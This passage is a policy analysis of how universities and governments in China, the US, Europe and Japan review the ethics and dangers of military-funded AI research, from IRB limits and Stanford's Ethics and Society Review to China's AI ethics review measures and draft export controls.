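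The students' age got most of the attention, but how they were selected may matter more for oversight. It is reasonable to select future weapons designers for their enthusiasm for weapons, but a class chosen this way is unlikely to include many people who will ask whether a weapon should exist. An 18-year-old with a mentor from the arms industry would also need considerable confidence to ask.

### What a worried student can do

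Suppose the student on the drone project discovers that the swarm will choose its own targets, and that in tests it sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks. The obvious person to tell is the supervisor, and a conscientious one might fix the problem or take it to the sponsor. But the supervisor also decides whether the student can submit a paper for review, and is mainly responsible for making sure the student keeps the work secret.

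Formal reporting duties do not help much with a problem such as a swarm that attacks ambulances, because it is not a breach of secrecy. Classified students in Nanjing must promptly report a leak or a serious risk of one, any attempt to bribe, threaten or recruit them, and important changes in their nationality, relationships or foreign contacts. Northwest A&F University makes all its staff and students responsible for stopping and reporting breaches of secrecy.

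The national rules include a chapter on protecting classified students' rights. It entitles them to advance notice of their obligations, suitable facilities, and fair treatment in assessments and prizes when they cannot publish. It gives them no right to refuse a task and no protection from punishment for raising a concern.

A student might also be able to raise concerns with an ethics committee or a laboratory safety office, though its members may not have clearance to hear the details. The Party committee has authority over both secrecy and the university's leaders, so a student with good connections might get further there. Defense laboratories may also have unpublished internal procedures for reporting hazards. The published rules for classified students do not set up such a channel, so a student depends on finding a sympathetic person with enough authority.

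A student can leave the project only with the approval of their department and the graduate school, and the restriction period still applies. A student who gives the test results to a journalist could face criminal charges.

### The October 2026 export rules

China has proposed export controls that single out some dangerous AI capabilities. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they want to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), covers large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15.

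The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. AI that helps find software flaws could be exported only with a license, Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry's spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could help attackers get into critical infrastructure, defense and government systems, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control. The ban would also cover the core technology of AI agents that serve national defense, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

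The controls exempt technology that is already public through academic papers or open-source releases. The exemption is practical, since China cannot recall a paper that anyone can download, but the controls therefore no longer cover a dangerous method once a university has published it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

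The rules for new releases are less clear. The commerce ministry promised almost immediate licenses for open-source releases and for joint research that uses foreign resources. A laboratory could presumably release a new program for finding software flaws after little more than paperwork, but it is unclear whether a program on the banned list would be treated as leniently. In either case, a student on a secret project would face a stricter check in the secrecy review before publication.

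Until the ministries adopt a final list, exporters must register before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. On October 22, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft does not restrict foreigners from using a restricted model through a website or app, because they do not receive the underlying technology.

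The controls apply only when technology leaves China. The draft bans the export of a malicious-code generator, but a university laboratory could build one and give it to the PLA without a license.

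## Stanford's review board and the limits of US ethics review

An American university can also approve a dangerous AI project without anyone judging the danger. The sponsor decides whether it wants the work, scientific reviewers judge the idea, and security officials check the researchers' foreign ties. Federal rules give the university's institutional review board (IRB) a narrower job than asking whether the results could hurt people. Since 2020, Stanford University has tried to fill this gap for some of its AI research, and critics of military funding have proposed stronger remedies.

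### What an institutional review board reviews

IRBs exist to protect the people researchers study. The federal regulation that governs them, the Common Rule, grew out of medical abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees the regulation. The current version, reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a board to find that researchers have minimized the risks to their subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits. The board also checks that researchers will choose subjects fairly, obtain their informed consent, and protect their privacy. It can demand changes, reject a study, or suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. University officials may overrule the board's approval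 of a study but not its rejection.

Few other bodies on campus have a veto as strong as this. But section 46.111 of the regulation limits the risks that a board may weigh. The board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The review is uneven because the board does count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit. For example, it may count scientific progress as a benefit of a study of how people recognize faces, but it should not count the risk that somebody might use the results to build a surveillance system.

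Military funding does not change this. The Pentagon's own copy of the Common Rule has the same definition of a human subject (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The limit on long-range effects was already in the Pentagon's earlier version (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The Congressional Research Service (2026) treated the 2018 revision as current in an April summary. HHS has been considering another revision, but the changes it gives as examples, such as exempting more low-risk research, would reduce review.

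There is a good reason for the limit, since without it a board could block a study of policing or welfare because its members feared what politicians would do with the findings. Even the founders of Stanford's review accept that concerns about IRB overreach are reasonable. But no other campus body has the job of considering these effects.

### A dataset with nobody in it

Suppose a professor wins a Pentagon grant to build a dataset for drone targeting. The team photographs military trucks and radar vehicles from the air at a test range and adds computer-generated pictures. A student marks the point on each image where a strike would do the most damage. A few drivers are visible but too blurred to identify.

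The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person or by using identifiable private information. Stanford University's *Human Subject* (2021) uses the same definition. The truck dataset has no human subjects, so it does not need the board's approval. An administrator might confirm this from a short form, and the team could then start work.

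If the team recruited 30 soldiers to test how quickly an operator can confirm the software's suggested targets, the soldiers would be human subjects. The board would ask whether they could refuse without trouble from their commanders and who would see their scores, and it could stop the experiment over either point. It still should not weigh the chance that the finished software would direct a missile at an ambulance, because that would be an effect of applying the knowledge gained from the research.

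Adding civilians to the pictures might not change much. Under the Common Rule, private information includes behavior in places where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. A busy street may well not qualify, even if faces are recognizable. The regulation's definition of research also excludes authorized operational activities in support of defense, and each agency decides which of its activities fall under this exclusion.

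The head of a federal department may apply the Common Rule to research that it does not normally cover. The Pentagon could therefore require a board to review the truck dataset, but the review would achieve little if the rule's limit on considering long-range effects still applied. University officials could also refuse the grant on their own authority, but they have no general duty to look for this kind of danger. Directive 3000.09 would apply only much later, if at all.

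### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's attempt to fill the gap began with an email about a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked that IRBs consider risks to human subjects but not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he developed her remark into a plan. That plan became the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a faculty panel that works with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Winners of HAI's research grants within the university cannot receive the money until they complete the review.

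*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which applicants attach a statement about the harm their project might do to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will reduce the harm and how doing so affects the design of the research. The founders added that requirement after early applicants used their statements to argue that the harm was unlikely.

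HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists, usually a professor from a related field and one from a different field, read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult proposals. It clears some projects immediately and asks the other teams to respond to its comments, which can lead to further exchanges or a meeting. The panel then recommends whether to release the money, but HAI makes the final decision.

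In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

A survey gives better evidence that the review changed research, since a team can answer questions without changing its project. Bernstein and colleagues wrote to the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, including 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again.

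The survey was small, so the 58% figure has an uncertainty range of 37% to 77%. The researchers were judging their own projects, some had applied because of the review, and those who thought it a waste of time may not have replied. The founders also evaluated their own program, although outsiders conducted the follow-up interviews. Still, the researchers' willingness to repeat the process is encouraging, because professors rarely ask for more paperwork.

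One of the first-year projects shows how the panel handled possible military misuse. A team wanted to train AI on satellite and aerial data for work on sustainability. The team acknowledged that armies and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had plenty of data and promised to limit its own work to sustainability. The panelists replied that acknowledging the danger did nothing to prevent it, and that the team's argument rested on an assumption about what data those states would want. An IRB would probably not have raised the subject, but the panel did not require the team to answer its objection, and the project went ahead.

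The review had more effect in a later case. Researchers were building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic when an example in the panel's instructions made them realize that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor its use. The panel wanted more, so the team consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel then developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

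By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million in AI research, Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation in a letter written with members of the review. Deliberate misuse was among the most common concerns:

| Risk raised by applicants or panelists | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening inequality | 60% |
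| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors or malfunctions in the AI | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of the design | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

The review still operates. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals with an August deadline, required a one-page ESR statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. HAI expected to make about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each. In the round it announced in April, 29 of 272 teams won a total of $2.17 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026).

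### Whether the review covers military grants

A Pentagon grant to a Stanford professor probably does not go through the ESR. The review is compulsory only for "participating programs", and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page names HAI as its partner. The page does not mention military grants, though Stanford may have an unpublicized arrangement for them. Otherwise, the professor with the truck dataset would have to volunteer for review. The panel has received some one-off requests, according to The Stanford Daily, but the founders made the review compulsory because they expected volunteers to be people who already cared about ethics.

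It is unclear whether all of HAI's own grants require the full review. In 2026, HAI and the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, offered up to $100,000 for research on AI and geopolitics. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* suggested projects such as using AI to monitor terrorist threats or illicit nuclear activities. HAI asked applicants for one to three paragraphs on ethics, but the call mentioned review only for merit and fit. HAI may have sent the winning proposals to the panel anyway. If it didn't, some of the grants closest to national security got a lighter review than grants for education or art.

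Stanford could extend the review to military grants without the Pentagon's permission. A university has to accept an award before a professor can spend it, so Stanford could wait to accept the money until the panel had finished, which usually takes one or two weeks. This seems practical for open research but would be much harder for classified work, since the panelists would need clearances.

The panel would also need to be willing to recommend against a grant. It did not do so in its first year, when the stakes were fairly low. Rejecting a multimillion-dollar Pentagon award could cost students their funding and the university its share for overhead, so officials would face considerable pressure to accept a promise of good behavior instead.

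### Biology's list of dangerous experiments

Biologists have faced more direct review. In 2011 two research groups showed they could make bird flu spread between ferrets. The next year the US government began reviewing certain federally funded experiments for danger to the public, and it later added rules for universities and for research on potential pandemic viruses.

The White House science office combined and expanded these rules in a May 2024 policy. The policy listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, and worrying results, such as making a disease spread more easily or resist treatment. A scientist whose project matched both lists had to report it to a committee at the university. If the committee agreed that the project matched, the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing the risks before work could begin. Experiments that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic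 also needed review by the federal department funding them. The policy encouraged scientists to consider the dangers of computer models that could help design such pathogens, but did not require review of the models.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. He gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, with stronger enforcement. The deadline passed that September without a new policy. It is less certain which rules apply in late 2026, so a laboratory planning such an experiment would be wise to ask its funding agency.

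The biology rules show that officials can require a review of a project's dangers before it starts, even when it has no human subjects. A similar policy for AI might cover research on software that writes malicious code or chooses human targets. Such a policy is plausible, since China already requires ethics committees for sensitive AI research.

But a list would not work as well for AI. Biologists know which virus they are working with, while AI researchers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and a program that recognizes trucks may need little adaptation to recognize ambulances. In biology, too, the agency that wants the research helps decide whether it is too dangerous, much as the Navy does at the Applied Physics Laboratory. The 2024 policy was also easy to undo because it rested on presidential authority rather than a statute.

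### Treating military money like industry money

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, who work at Harvard and MIT, argue that universities should improve their ethical oversight of military-funded AI research, be more open about it, and state how much collaboration on autonomous weapons they will accept. The authors fear that such weapons will make wars easier to start by keeping the attacker's soldiers out of danger. But they oppose broad limits on basic AI research, partly because so much of it has both civilian and military uses.

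One modest reform would be to give military funding the same scrutiny as industry funding. When a drug company pays for a study, journals expect the researchers to disclose the funding, and universities check whether they have a financial interest in the result and whether the company can delay publication. For military grants, the equivalent might be a public list of sponsors and project summaries, and a check for informal promises about what the team will publish.

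This would be inexpensive and would help students who want to know who is paying for their work. It would have been especially useful at MIT after the university stopped publishing its list of sponsored research. But universities designed these checks to catch bias and secrecy, so the professor with the truck dataset could pass them easily by disclosing the Pentagon grant, owning no shares in an arms company, and publishing everything.

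Funders could also ask the scientists who review proposals about potential harm. Stanford HAI recommended this in its 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, which already requires applicants to describe how their work might benefit society. Stanford HAI suggested adding one or two suitable reviewers to existing panels instead of creating a separate process. The Pentagon could do the same for its open calls. It would still choose the reviewers and the winners, but at least one reviewer would have to give a written opinion on the danger.

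### A formal power of veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics reviews without the power to stop anything may make matters worse, because they let institutions feel they have dealt with a problem. It proposes committees with a protected right of veto that could act when a university considers a military grant, chooses a software license, publishes results, or enters a partnership with an arms company. The grounds for a veto would include a credible prospect of military use, surveillance of marginalized groups, or violations of international law. Researchers could appeal, and those who objected to a project would be protected from retaliation.

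The proposal would give people a binding say in decisions about technologies likely to harm them. On a committee dealing with surveillance, for example, members of the monitored communities would have the same power as technical experts. This goes much further than Stanford's panel, which consists of professors and some university staff.

The timing is sensible because a committee could stop the truck dataset before the university signed the contract, while the university still controlled the decision. A veto after publication would be almost useless, as Meta found when Chinese military researchers adapted its openly available model despite its terms of use. But Sahoo and colleagues are inconsistent about what the veto should cover. They want it to apply to the transfer and use of research but not to inquiry or publication, yet they also suggest reviewing grants before the research starts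 and delaying publication while someone assesses the risks.

The grounds for a veto are also very broad. Almost all applied research funded by the Pentagon has a credible prospect of military use, since that is why the Pentagon pays for it. A committee that applied these grounds literally would reject software that warns pilots of a collision along with software that selects targets. The committee would need a narrower test, perhaps based on what the software could do and how easily others could copy it.

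Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a simple mathematical model, which is weak evidence. One part of the model divides responsibility equally among six people or offices and gives each a 95% chance of coordinating with the next, which leaves only about 13% of the responsibility enforceable. With a veto the figure is 100%, but only because the model assumes it. The model cannot show whether a real committee would use its veto, or whether a university that needed the money would appoint members who would never use it.

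Sahoo and colleagues also offer IRBs as a precedent, which is partly fair. IRBs show that universities can live with a committee that can stop a professor's research. But their power covers a limited question and is backed by a federal regulation. A university that created a veto over military-funded research by itself would lack that backing and might lose grants to less careful competitors. Sahoo and colleagues recognize the competition problem, which is one reason they want funders and conferences to adopt similar rules.

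### Civil clauses in Europe and Japan

A university could also refuse all military research. In Germany, many universities and research institutes have adopted "civil clauses", which commit them to peaceful and civilian work. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) supports these clauses and traces them to the Technical University of Berlin, which opened in 1946 and wanted to break with its predecessor's work for the Nazi war effort. Similarly, the 1954 founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, states that it has "no concern with work for military requirements".

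The Science Council of Japan made the same kind of commitment in 1950, when it pledged never to do research for war, and repeated it in 1967. In 2015 the defense ministry began funding university research directly for the first time. The council reaffirmed its position in 2017 and objected to the government's involvement in the research, but the ministry's program shows that a national council's pledge does not stop a government from offering money.

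European governments have been moving in the same direction since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military uses, and Germany's research ministry wanted civilian and military institutions to work together more closely. That June the directors of DESY, a German particle physics laboratory, opened a discussion about whether to keep its rule limiting research to civilian purposes, and opponents started a petition. Bavaria went further the same year and passed a law banning such rules, known as civil clauses, at its public universities.

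Civil clauses are simpler to apply than the other proposals because nobody has to predict what the software will do. A German university with a strict clause would refuse the truck dataset as soon as it learned what the data was for. Professors would not need clearances to make that decision, and students would know the rule before they enrolled.

A project's funding source is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A civilian-funded program that finds flaws in other people's software could do far more harm than a military-funded study of battlefield medicine, yet a civil clause might prohibit only the study. Armies can also use published civilian research. Civil clauses are better suited to people who mainly object to universities taking part in war, as many of MIT's protesters did, than to people who want to prevent dangerous AI.

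They would also be very expensive for universities like Johns Hopkins and MIT. MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory over a narrower restriction. A clause that applied only to new campus grants would be easier to adopt, but it would not cover the largest military laboratories.

### The KAIST boycott

Researchers can pressure a university even without formal power over it. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading science university in South Korea, opened a center for military AI with Hanwha Systems, a Korean arms company. That April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of the whole university. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Australia,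 organized the boycott, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, quickly denied that the university had such plans and made the promise. The researchers called off the boycott within a week. No ethics committee or government agency had to act, and the few dozen researchers got a clearer commitment from KAIST than protesters have got from many American universities over years.

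However, KAIST kept the center and its partnership with Hanwha, and the researchers had no right to inspect the work. The center's announced projects included command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software for recognizing and tracking objects. All of these could contribute to a weapon without breaking KAIST's promise. If Shin was right that KAIST never intended to build autonomous weapons, the boycott may not have changed the research at all.

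KAIST was also unusually vulnerable to this kind of pressure because it depends on its international reputation and on exchanges with foreign scientists. A boycott would have less effect on a laboratory whose staff already need security clearances and seldom work with foreigners. It would also be harder to organize, since the researchers knew about KAIST's center only because it had been announced publicly.

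## China's AI ethics review rules and secret research

Chinese universities must review some AI research for ethics before it starts, even when it has no human subjects. Two sets of national trial measures require this. Nine civilian bodies and one military body issued the first, which covers all science and technology, in September 2023. Ten civilian departments adopted the second, which covers AI, in March 2026. Neither set exempts military research or explains how a committee should review a project that its members are not cleared to see.

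### Two rules to read together

Both rules carry out a 2022 policy of the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet. The policy, which CSET translates as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, made universities and other research institutions mainly responsible for ethics review and gave the science ministry overall oversight.

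The 2023 measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, took effect that December. They cover research on people and animals, as well as other research that may endanger life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The dataset of military trucks for drone targeting could therefore need review in China, though it would not need approval from an American institutional review board (IRB).

The AI measures, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, are dated March 20, 2026, and took effect immediately. The government announced them on April 3, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures add human dignity to the list of concerns and set questions and deadlines for AI projects. On matters they don't cover, the 2023 measures apply.

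CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* is an English translation of the draft AI rules. The principles changed before the final version. For example, the drafters dropped respect for intellectual property and added privacy.

### Who sits on a committee

Under China's 2023 rules, a university must have an ethics committee if it works in the life sciences, medicine or AI and its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The later AI measures refer back to this condition. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation of the measures' final text, describes the requirement more broadly, as a duty of every university, research institution and company that develops AI. Neither the 2023 rules nor the AI measures define a sensitive area, so a university has some room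 to decide that it does not work in one.

The committee needs at least seven members, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation of the 2023 rules. The members must include scientists from relevant fields, experts in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the university. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. For AI projects, the 2026 measures also call for experts in AI technology and its applications. The university has to provide staff, an office and money, and make sure the committee can work independently.

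A university whose committee is not competent to review a project can use an outside ethics service center, which a province or ministry sets up and supervises. A center may review projects or re-examine other reviewers' decisions, but it may not do both for the same project.

### From application to decision

The project leader's application to the committee must give the source of funding and describe the algorithm, the data, the tests, the planned software and hardware, and the expected uses and users. The leader also submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. The committee therefore learns who is paying for the work and what the software is for, information that protesters at MIT had trouble getting about research at their own university.

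The committee considers whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. It checks for bias in the training data and asks whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference. Users must be able to control the system and intervene in its basic operation. The committee also looks at what the developers disclose about the system's purpose and risks, whether their records would let someone trace a failure, and how they protect privacy.

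Most of these questions suit a hospital system or a delivery app better than a weapon. The required risk assessment covers the technology's expected uses, and none of the questions is about theft or deliberate misuse by others. A committee could still raise those dangers when it compares risks and benefits.

There are four routes through the system, and a high-risk project has to take more than one of them:

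| Route | When it applies | Who reviews the project | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | A meeting of at least five committee members | 30 days after the committee accepts the application |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes and routine follow-ups | At least two members | The same 30 days |
| Expert re-examination | Work on the national high-risk list, after the committee's initial approval | An outside panel of at least five experts | 30 days after the application arrives |
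| Emergency | Public emergencies and similar situations | The committee, under its own emergency procedure | 72 hours |

At a general meeting, two thirds of the members present must agree on a decision. They can approve the project, reject it, or tell the team to revise it and the committee will review it again (修改后再审, which Geopolitechs mistranslates as "approval after modification"). The committee can extend the 30-day period in complex cases. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it has seven working days to decide again.

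Under the simplified route, a project goes to a full meeting if the reviewers disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion.

In an emergency, the committee should generally finish its part of a high-risk project's review within 36 hours, before the outside experts begin. The 2023 measures count the experts' time toward the 72 hours for emergency review. They also forbid using urgency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards.

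The high-risk list has three entries: systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilize the public or steer its opinions; and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. The newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) printed the list with an explanation of the new measures. All three were already on the 2023 list, which also included four kinds of biological and medical research, such as changing the genes of human embryos.

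### A firefighting swarm at Beihang

Suppose a laboratory at Beihang University wants to build software for drones that fight forest fires. The drones would decide where to fly and where to drop water without waiting for an operator. A bad decision could injure firefighters on the ground or put a drone in the path of a rescue helicopter.

The committee first decides whether the project belongs on the high-risk list, which it almost certainly does. At the meeting, members might ask whether the fire commander can recall the drones, and what the drones do if smoke blocks their cameras or the radio fails. They could send the plan back and require the team to add a manual override.

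Once the committee is satisfied, Beihang applies for re-examination. Universities that belong to a central government body apply directly to the responsible ministry, and other universities apply to their province. Beihang applies to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which appoints the re-examination panel. The panel must include specialists in fields such as ethics and law and may not include anyone from Beihang's committee.

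Under the 2023 measures, the panel checks that the committee's initial opinion follows the law and assesses the risks reasonably, taking into account the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. That wording gives a panel grounds for accepting more risk in a field where China is behind. Two thirds of the experts have to agree on the panel's opinion, and Beihang's committee then bases its final decision on it. If nobody asks for revisions or more time, the two stages take about two months.

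Beihang then has 30 days to register the project on a national platform. The committee should check it at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for an ordinary project, and can suspend or end it. If the team later wanted to fly the drones over towns, the risks would change so much that the project would need a new review and re-examination.

This review comes much earlier than the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. The Chinese rules cover scientific research as well as product development, and a team that starts without approval can be punished. The rules also cover the drones' software whether or not the drones are armed.

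The scope of the high-risk list depends heavily on how a committee reads it, because neither text defines "highly autonomous". If an operator had to confirm each release of water, the team could argue that the software only gives advice and does not need re-examination. The Pentagon's senior review has a similar gap.

A program that finds flaws in other people's software is another uncertain case. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so a committee might treat such a program as a decision system for a risky situation. Or it might decide that the program doesn't make the kind of decisions the list covers, in which case the project could go ahead with only the university's own approval.

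The AI measures let some high-risk projects skip re-examination because a regulator already checks their ethics. This applies in areas such as deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and public chatbots, where developers must register with the government or get its permission.

### When the army is the customer

If the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wanted to use the same software to find and attack vehicles, the danger to life would be greater. No provision excludes a project because the army is paying for it, and the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC) was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 measures.

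That signature suggests that military leaders accepted the principle of ethics review, but it does not show which military institutions have to follow the procedure. The ministries sent the official notice to provincial governments, departments of the State Council and "relevant units", without naming any part of the PLA. Apart from the signature, the 2023 text does not mention the armed forces.

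The procedure is also written for institutions under a civilian chain of command. Under the measures, an institution applies to the "competent department", defined as a department of the State Council or a province. Beihang can apply to its ministry even for a project with a military customer, but a military academy under the CMC has no such department above it. Either the academy follows a separate procedure or nobody outside it re-examines its work.

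The main provision on secrecy is a single sentence in Article 3 of the 2023 measures, which requires institutions to follow the relevant laws when a review involves secrets, national security or other sensitive matters. This could mean that ethics committees review secret projects while obeying the secrecy laws, or that defense officials handle those projects under their own rules.

Other parts of the 2023 measures support the first reading. Committees must have a system for managing secrets, members may not disclose state secrets they learn during a review, and the experts who re-examine projects must also protect secrets. These duties would have little purpose if committees never saw secret work. But the measures also give priority to a ministry's special rules for its own field, provided they fit the spirit of the measures. China's general secrecy rules for research leave defense projects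 to the departments in charge of them, and ethics review could easily work the same way.

The 2026 measures do not settle the question. They contain no clause on the military or on state secrets, and no military body issued them. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists ten issuing departments, including the central bank and the internet regulator. The CMC's commission may not have joined them because the army regulates its own AI, or because the new measures deal mostly with industry. Its absence does not exempt universities, since Article 3 and the secrecy duties from 2023 still apply to matters the AI measures do not cover.

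The industry ministry has the most influence over how broadly the rules apply. It leads AI ethics governance, interprets the 2026 measures with other departments, and can write special rules for its own institutions. It also supervises Beihang and promotes military-civil fusion. If Beihang applied for re-examination of the attack swarm, the ministry would choose the experts to judge it, even though other officials there might want the project to succeed.

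A partnership could take the decision even further from the university, because the measures allow institutions working together on a project to accept each other's ethics reviews. A university that built the swarm with a military institute could perhaps rely on the institute's approval without knowing much about how the institute reached it.

### Reviewing a secret project

A proper review of a secret drone swarm project would need at least five people with clearance at the meeting, including experts in ethics and law. A defense university may be able to find them, though the group would be small and its members would probably know the researchers. If it can't, it could show its committee a version of the plan with the classified details removed. That might be enough to judge whether an operator can stop the drones, but not whether the software can reliably recognize an ambulance.

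Tsinghua University's rules on its records offer only weak evidence that nobody reviews the ethics of its projects. Under the rules, which 清华大学 (2025) revised that June, a separate office manages defense research, and the university keeps records from each project. Those from the approval stage include feasibility studies, budgets, applications, evaluations and contracts. The rules do not name an ethics decision among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and Tsinghua could file an ethics decision with the other evaluations.

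The ethics rules give students a way to file complaints, which China's rules for students in classified research lack. Anyone may report a breach of research ethics to the university or the government, and ethics committees have to accept complaints and help investigate them. A student who learned that a swarm mistook ambulances for military trucks could go to the committee. The student would still have to avoid revealing secrets to members without clearance, and neither set of rules protects against retaliation.

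### The army's own procedure

The PLA has no known published procedure for reviewing the ethics of AI research. It may well have a confidential one, and its engineers certainly discuss the dangers of AI. The public material consists of principles, articles and a few descriptions of research.

Chinese officials have called for "human primacy" in military operations and for weapons that always remain under human control, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*. In July 2025 an article in the PLA's official newspaper urged the military to conduct "ethical and legal research" on humanoid robots, because using them widely could lead to indiscriminate killing. The South China Morning Post noted that the newspaper did not give the authors' affiliations. The article shows that people can raise the subject in an official newspaper, but it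 does not bind any laboratory.

The PLA also has a political reason to limit autonomous systems. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, finds that the PLA's idea of military ethics is fundamentally political, since the Party controls the army directly. A machine that acted outside its commanders' control would threaten the Party as well as civilians.

In 2024 a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing described an "AI commander" that had supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. The team confined it to a laboratory. The South China Morning Post attributed this restriction to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which the CMC commands the real army. The restriction is firm, but its purpose is to protect the Party's authority, and it would not prevent the PLA from using a less ambitious system that chose targets under a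 general's orders.

It is unclear whether the AI commander would be on the high-risk list under the civilian rules. It is highly autonomous, but a computer war game does not endanger anyone. A cautious committee would consider how the software is expected to be used, while a more relaxed one could put this off until somebody wanted to connect it to real forces.

### How the committees work in practice

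The government probably has good information about the committees, because a university must register each new one within 30 days and report on its work and high-risk projects by March 31 every year. A user manual for the registration platform dates from November 2023. But no public total of registered committees has been found, nor any count of the projects they have refused. The 2023 measures require openness about the rules and procedures of review, but not necessarily about individual decisions.

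The best available figures come from a mid-2024 survey by Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, which received usable answers from 313 institutions, including 99 universities. About 87% of the universities had an ethics committee, compared with 78% of research institutes and 19% of companies. Ten of the university committees had fewer than the seven members required by the 2023 rules. Ethicists, lawyers and sociologists were scarce on committees at all three types of institution.

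These figures probably make AI review look more developed than it is. Xia and colleagues approached only institutions that had received major national grants in biomedicine and health, a field with a much longer tradition of ethics review than AI. The people who ran each institution's ethics work filled in the questionnaire, so the answers may be flattering. A university in the survey could have a committee experienced in reviewing drug trials that had never examined a target-recognition program. Even so, some institutions reported inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in following projects after approval.

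An earlier article, *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou, Sun and Zhou, 2024), is more critical. It describes committees that stamp grant applications without a real review because the deadlines leave no time for one. Some projects are not properly reviewed after they are funded either. At universities, committees were concentrated in medical schools. Most small or secret research institutes had no committee, although Zhou, Sun and Zhou thought the risks of these institutes' work should not be underestimated.

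That observation is the most direct evidence about secret research. It deserves some weight because the Army Medical University funded the article, so hostility to the military is an unlikely motive. But the article gives no numbers for secret institutes, and it was written soon after the 2023 measures came out, so many institutes may have set up committees since.

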